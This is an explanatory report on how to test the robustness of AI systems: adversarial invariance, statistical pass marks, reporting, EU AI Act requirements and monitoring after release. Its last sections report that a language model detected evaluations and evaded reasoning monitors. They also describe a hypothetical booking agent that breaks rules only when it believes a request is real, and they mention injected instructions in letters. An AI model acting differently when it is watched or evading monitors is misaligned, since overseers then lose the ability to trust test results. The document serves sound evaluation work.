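Changing only 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. Most attack tests keep the original label after a small edit, on the assumption that the correct label hasn't changed. A model that ignores every change of up to 20 pixels will still answer "3", and these tests will count that as correct. The same could happen with eye photographs, where an early sign of retinopathy may be a tiny red dot. A model whose answer for a healthy eye is guaranteed to stay the same under any change of that size will miss the dot.

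In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this excessive invariance. They edited handwritten digits, changing no pixel by more than 40% of the brightness range, and asked 40 people to label the results. They then tested a model whose certified accuracy under changes of this size was 87%.

On 100 automatically edited digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The mathematically valid certificate guaranteed that the model would keep its answer, even when the edit had made that answer wrong.

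When Tramèr and colleagues changed a limited number of pixels in an image of a digit and people saw a different digit, an undefended network agreed with those people 80% of the time. Five defended models agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. In a further experiment, training against larger changes made models agree with people even less often.

This happens because pixel distance doesn't match meaning. One edit may add invisible noise while another of the same size replaces the object in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure that matched meaning perfectly would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

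Ordinary test scores do not reveal excessive invariance, because the test set contains few such edited digits. In this dataset, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 and is hard for an attacker to alter, so training against attacks can favour this shortcut too, even though it isn't what makes a digit an 8. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

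The experiments used digits because no other image task had models that resisted such large changes. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit, can reliably fool people. Before setting a limit for eye photographs, the insurer should ask specialists to grade some edited photographs without seeing the originals.

### Steady for different reasons

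Two models can pass the same test in different ways. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small language models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while the user expressed varying degrees of doubt about the science. None of the models presented settled science as one view among several. On climate questions, strong doubt roughly tripled Llama's use of phrases asserting the consensus. Qwen used somewhat more of them, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

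Cheon then trained probes to detect from each model's internal activations whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probe was 100% accurate for Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concludes that Qwen's steadiness was active, because the model represented the doubt internally and counteracted it, while Mistral's was accidental, because the doubt was largely missing from its activations.

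Suppose a hospital's booking agent ignores every malicious instruction written in Thai. It may recognize the attacks, or it may read Thai badly. If it reads Thai badly, an update that improves its Thai could make it easier to attack. The tester can check which is true by giving it harmless Thai instructions that it should follow.

Mistral was steady in the single-turn test, but its statements of the consensus became stronger over five turns of mounting scepticism about climate change. The single-turn test had not applied enough pressure to show this.

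But Cheon's results don't show that a model stays firm for longer if it registers the user's doubt. Qwen registered the doubt but lost more of its assertiveness over the five turns than either of the other models. Llama also registered it, and with a sceptical user it rebutted vaccine myths less firmly but climate myths more firmly. Probing can show that two models differ, but testers still have to try longer conversations and other subjects.

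The evidence that Mistral failed to register the doubt is also limited. A score of 72% is better than chance, so some information was present. The reported error ranges imply only about 50 examples per model. Cheon also tried to show that Llama's internal signal caused its behaviour, but the result was not statistically significant.

### What improves several scores at once

The best evidence for a link comes from training on more varied data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* gives part of the reason. At least 16 million of the 200 million web images it examined (about 8%) were drawings, paintings and other renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of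 ImageNet's training set. Varied data can therefore raise several scores by covering several test conditions, even if learning to handle one does not help with another.

Hesse and colleagues compared 326 image models on nine qualities, including three kinds of robustness. They measured robustness as a model's accuracy under attack, on damaged images, or on unfamiliar styles such as sketches, each divided by its ordinary accuracy. The table shows average scores before and after a change in training or design.

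| Change | Models per group | Attack | Damage | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| Larger training set, Transformers | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| Learning from unlabelled images, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
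| Training on images paired with text | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Training first on unlabelled images was the only change that noticeably raised all three average scores, though its gain on damaged images was not statistically significant. Adversarial training helped greatly against attacks, but its effects on the other two scores could be due to chance.

Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation across all 326 models between resistance to attack and either of the other two kinds of robustness. But in a smaller set of models similar to an earlier study's, they found correlations of 0.65 and 0.69. The correlations were negative among convolutional networks and positive among Transformers, so a correlation measured in one family of models could have the opposite sign in another.

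A weak attack can also make robustness appear to improve. One long training recipe raised the average attack score from 0.12 to 0.47, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under the stronger AutoAttack. But switching to AutoAttack did not change the study's significant correlations. Most of the nine qualities tended to improve together. For example, models that relied less on backgrounds tended to do better on all three kinds of robustness.

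Data quality matters as well as quantity. Zimmerli and colleagues found that DINOv2, trained on carefully selected images, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. They also fine-tuned a network on photographs overlaid with geometric patterns. The network then handled patterns with a different structure but not patterns with different colours, so the benefit did not extend even to every version of the same attack.

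Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that rewording, added noise and similar changes each had only a minor effect on language models' average accuracy. They suggest that these changes act as largely interchangeable kinds of noise. But similar averages don't show that each change affects the same models or questions, and the study did not cover strong attacks.

### Is robustness one property?

These results are consistent with Freiesleben and Grote's view that robustness is a single concept, because their four-part definition fits every test here. But the results are evidence against treating robustness as a single trait that a model has more or less of. For example, adversarial training can make a model more resistant to pixel changes but more dependent on backgrounds, and there is no general answer to whether that model has become more robust.

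A simple test can still save work when the tester has checked its results against those of the more laborious test on similar models. The screening programme could blur stored photographs to choose three of ten candidate models, then test only those three in the clinics. It could not use the blur test to decide whether any of the three had passed, and the insurer would still have to test its model with an attack.

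## Setting pass marks and reporting the results

The screening programme should decide before the test what tolerance it will apply to the results from the clinics, because anyone who has already seen the results can pick a tolerance that the model happens to meet.

### From the cost of failure to a tolerance

Suppose the programme screens 20,000 patients a year and 3.7% of them, or 740, have severe disease. The rate comes from the Indian photographs; the other figures are invented. Each one-point drop in the model's referral rate for these patients means about seven more missed patients a year. If the programme will accept at most 40 more, the tolerance is 40/740, or about 5 percentage points. A programme ten times as large with the same limit could tolerate a drop of only about half a point.

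The tolerance can be looser if a person checks the output:

tolerance = H / (N × (1 − c) × k)

Here H is the extra harm the programme will accept in a year, N is the number of patients with severe disease, c is the share of the model's misses that a person catches in time, and k is the harm from each uncaught miss. If the programme measures harm in missed patients, k is 1. If a nurse reviews every photograph the model clears and catches half of its misses, the tolerance doubles to about 11 points.

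However, the nurse may catch fewer than half of the misses on a worse scanner, because a photograph too blurred for the model is probably hard for her to read too. If she caught only a fifth of them, an 11-point drop would leave about 65 more patients without a referral. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of several AI agents without evidence that they fail independently. The same caution applies to a model and a nurse, so the programme should test them together.

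The limit of 40 is a judgment about how much vision loss to accept in return for screening more people, and it depends on what would happen to those people without the model.

Severity matters as well as frequency. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as

risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation

In another invented example, a hospital's booking agent double-books 2% of requests, at a cost of €10 each. It also sends a patient's records to a stranger in one request in 100,000, at a cost of €20,000. Each fault costs an average of €0.20 per request, but the second is much harder to measure. A test of 3,000 requests has a 3% chance of including at least one such disclosure. The hospital would do better to block these disclosures than to estimate their rate, for example with separate software that checks every outgoing message and that the agent can't switch off.

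### How many trials a low failure rate needs

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and under 0.01% takes about 30,000.

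A good system can fail such a strict test. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is only 41%. A larger test can allow some failures and still support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%. A test of 473 trials can allow one failure, and a test of 1,000 can allow four. The system with a 0.3% failure rate would pass the 1,000-trial test about 82% of the time.

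The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test. If a developer tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 22%.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose 300 photographs come from 30 patients, ten from each, and failures on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of trials is then

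300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

and a clean test supports only "under 5.5%". Ten rewordings of one request to the booking agent cause the same problem.

### When an attacker chooses the case

The bound of 3/n applies to cases drawn at random from the same source as the test, but an attacker chooses cases deliberately. Suppose one letter in 10,000 contains a phrase that makes the booking agent cancel another patient's appointment. A test of 300 ordinary letters would almost certainly include no such letter, and the claim that the agent fails on under 1% of letters would be true. An attacker who discovers the phrase can still put it in every letter and succeed every time.

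More random letters would not solve this. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 0.01%, the rate in this example.

A tester could count attackers instead of letters. If 300 independent attackers, each with a week and full knowledge of the system, all failed, the result would support the claim that under 1% of such attackers succeed within a week. That claim is useful but takes a lot of work to establish. It also covers only attackers like those in the test, and next year's attackers may know methods that nobody has published yet. A report on attacks should therefore state the threat model, and shouldn't use a test in which every attack failed to estimate the probability that the system will be successfully attacked in real use.

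### One score or a profile

Rabanser and colleagues average three of their measures for agents (consistency, robustness and predictability) into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately because serious violations are rare and an average could hide them. A hypothetical comparison of two booking agents shows how this could happen.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.90 |
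| Robustness | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Average of these three | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Requests with a serious violation | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |
| Average with safety as a fourth score | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Agent B's safety score is 0.996, because 99.6% of its requests had no serious violation. Agent B stays well ahead when the average includes this score, but at 500 requests a day it would commit about two serious violations daily.

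A single score makes it easier to draw up a shortlist, but its weights reflect someone's opinion about how much consistency makes up for a lack of robustness. A profile that lists each score in its own row lets buyers apply their own weights. It also gives sellers more chances to pick a flattering result, so buyers should set a minimum for each row before seeing the results. When there are many rows, the minimums need a margin for chance, as does the lowest of many group scores.

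### A one-page report

This form reports a test of the screening programme's claim. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On each of scanners B, C and D, the share of patients with severe disease who are referred is at most 5 percentage points lower than on scanner A |
| System version | Retinopathy model 3.0.2, standard quality threshold, March 2026 camera software, no nurse review |
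| Conditions | The programme's own nurses in 12 clinics; 500 patients with severe disease per scanner, none of them in the training data; an ungradable photograph counts as a miss unless the clinic refers the patient |
| Baseline | Scanner A, trained photographers: 460 of 500 referred (92.0%) |
| Result: drop in percentage points, with 95% interval | B: 0.8 (−2.6 to 4.2); C: 1.2 (−2.3 to 4.7); D: 4.0 (0.3 to 7.7) |
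| Worst case | Patients over 60 on scanner D: 150 of 180 referred (83%; interval 77% to 88%), the lowest of six combinations of scanner and age group |
| Not tested | Edited photographs, other scanners, clinics outside the programme, newer camera software |

Scanners B and C pass because their whole intervals lie below 5 points. The measured drop on scanner D is also below 5 points, but the true drop could be as large as 7.7, so the test neither establishes nor refutes the claim for D. If the true drop is 4 points, narrowing the interval enough to establish the claim would take about 6,900 patients with severe disease on each scanner. Photographing the same patients with both scanners A and D would probably take far fewer, because differences between patients would cancel out.

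These intervals treat the patients as independent. If results vary between the 12 clinics, the intervals are too narrow, and the passes for B and C become doubtful.

Pan and colleagues consider a system successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. For an ungradable photograph, that makes sense only if the clinic has someone who can take over the case.

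Pan and colleagues recommend a longer document, a "reliability case", which also describes how the owner will monitor the system after release and what would make the evidence out of date.

### What European law requires

The official definitions of robustness do not give a pass mark. ISO, the international standards body, asks in its AI vocabulary for steady performance "under any circumstances", which no finite test could confirm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses another ISO definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, with the wording "a variety of circumstances". The second definition is easier to satisfy, but neither specifies the circumstances or how far performance may drop.

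The European Union's AI Act doesn't set numbers either. Its main provision on robustness, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or to evaluate people's creditworthiness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience to deliberate attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and treats this as cybersecurity. The screening programme's test therefore falls under paragraph 4 and the insurer's under paragraph 5.

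There is a good argument for leaving out numbers because, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, tests and thresholds must fit a system's operating conditions. A limit that suits an eye clinic might make no sense for a credit model. But a company that wants to comply still has to know what "appropriate" means. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find several other obstacles to compliance.

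The Act regulates whole systems, while most machine learning research tests models. Besides its model, the retinopathy system includes a camera, a quality check, a database and a screen where the nurse reads the result. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component, followed by an overall assessment that combines the results. This is difficult when components affect each other, as the quality check and the model do. A test in the clinics covers these interactions but may not show which component caused a failure.

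The required level is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as a more specific statement of what "appropriate" means for robustness, although it sounds stricter. The phrase does not require perfection, because the Act also accepts some remaining risk and requires companies to balance its requirements. They note that the wording for attacks is slightly weaker, and suggest this is because a company has less control over attackers, who keep changing their methods, than over accidents.

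The Act does not define "consistent" performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a measure over time could count as consistency, but a model that consistently performs badly would also meet that definition. Even if a model's true referral rate stays at 92%, the rate measured in monthly tests of 100 patients with severe disease will vary with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

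A company can also influence its robustness result by choosing which accuracy measure to use, because the Act leaves that choice open and testers usually calculate robustness from accuracy. Nolte and colleagues compare this to "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the measure that makes a model look fairest. They want European standards and guidelines to specify how companies should choose the accuracy measure.

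The division between accidents and attacks causes another problem. An older law, the EU Cybersecurity Act, counts both as cyber threats, so it uses "cybersecurity" more broadly than Article 15 does. A certificate under the older law can still serve as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

European standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into testable ones. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

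The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, cites the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which include medical devices and so probably the retinopathy system.

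The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management in companies that supply AI systems. The others were still in development.

Work on the robustness standard has partly restarted. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, records the original plan for prEN 18229-2 to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed that number for a draft on transparency. Robustness now has its own part, prEN 18229-5, and DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date.

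Until the European standards are ready, companies have only general guidance. By November 2025, the EU had adopted only one international robustness standard, an overview of methods for assessing neural networks that Tamponi and colleagues describe as highly generic. The Spanish AI agency AESIA has published an interim guide to robustness, but it isn't legally binding.

The cybersecurity standard is further along. The draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282), went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It has sections on the attacker's assumed knowledge, when to repeat tests, and acceptance criteria. It states that it can't guarantee protection against every attack. A company may replace a measure that isn't reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its documentation.

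### Why a result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system under one set of conditions, and it can quickly become out of date. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026. In one test, it asked the model for help evading the screening meant to stop misuse of biology. With OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Reporting only that "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses" or "GPT-6.2 Astra complies" would have been wrong for at least one of these variants.

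Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. For the booking agent, even a renamed field in the clinic's database may require a new test. They would apply the same rule to systems that learn from their own experience, treating each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version.

Performance can also fall because the patients, cameras or diseases have changed, even if nobody has changed the system. Monitoring can catch some of this with little effort. For example, a rise in the share of ungradable photographs might point to a dirty lens or a new camera. But such signs can't reveal concept shift, a change in the right answer for a given photograph, so the programme also needs specialists to grade a random sample of recent photographs, including some that the model cleared.

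Each check needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A monthly check with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise at least one in 46% of years, on average. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem, so the choice depends on how much harm false alarms and late detection would each cause.

Incident counts can be interpreted only alongside a measure of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019, and divided each company's monthly count by the miles driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points,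 and the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. Incidents in clinics probably cluster too, since one damaged camera can spoil a whole day's photographs.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models may detect a test and behave differently during it, a problem that a larger sample can't solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

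Suppose the booking agent breaks a rule in 2% of requests that it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. It recognizes 80% of test requests and wrongly suspects a test in 5% of real ones (invented figures). Its measured failure rate is then

0.20 × 2% = 0.4%

but its rate in use is

0.95 × 2% = 1.9%

Testing 30,000 requests instead of 300 would only measure the 0.4% more precisely.

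A tester can search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, and report results with and without those cases. This helps only when the agent writes down its suspicion, and an agent that can evade monitors may not. The cases with such remarks may also differ from the rest in other ways, since artificial-looking requests are easier to recognize as tests and may be easier or harder to handle.

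It is better to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI tried to forecast misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra by simulating deployment with traffic from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. The hospital could have its agent process old patient letters, with names and dates changed, using a full copy of its database. It should then compare the failure rate with the rate in a random sample of real bookings that staff have checked. If the real rate is clearly higher, the agent may have recognized the test, or new letters may differ from the old ones. In either case, the hospital should base its decision on the checked bookings.
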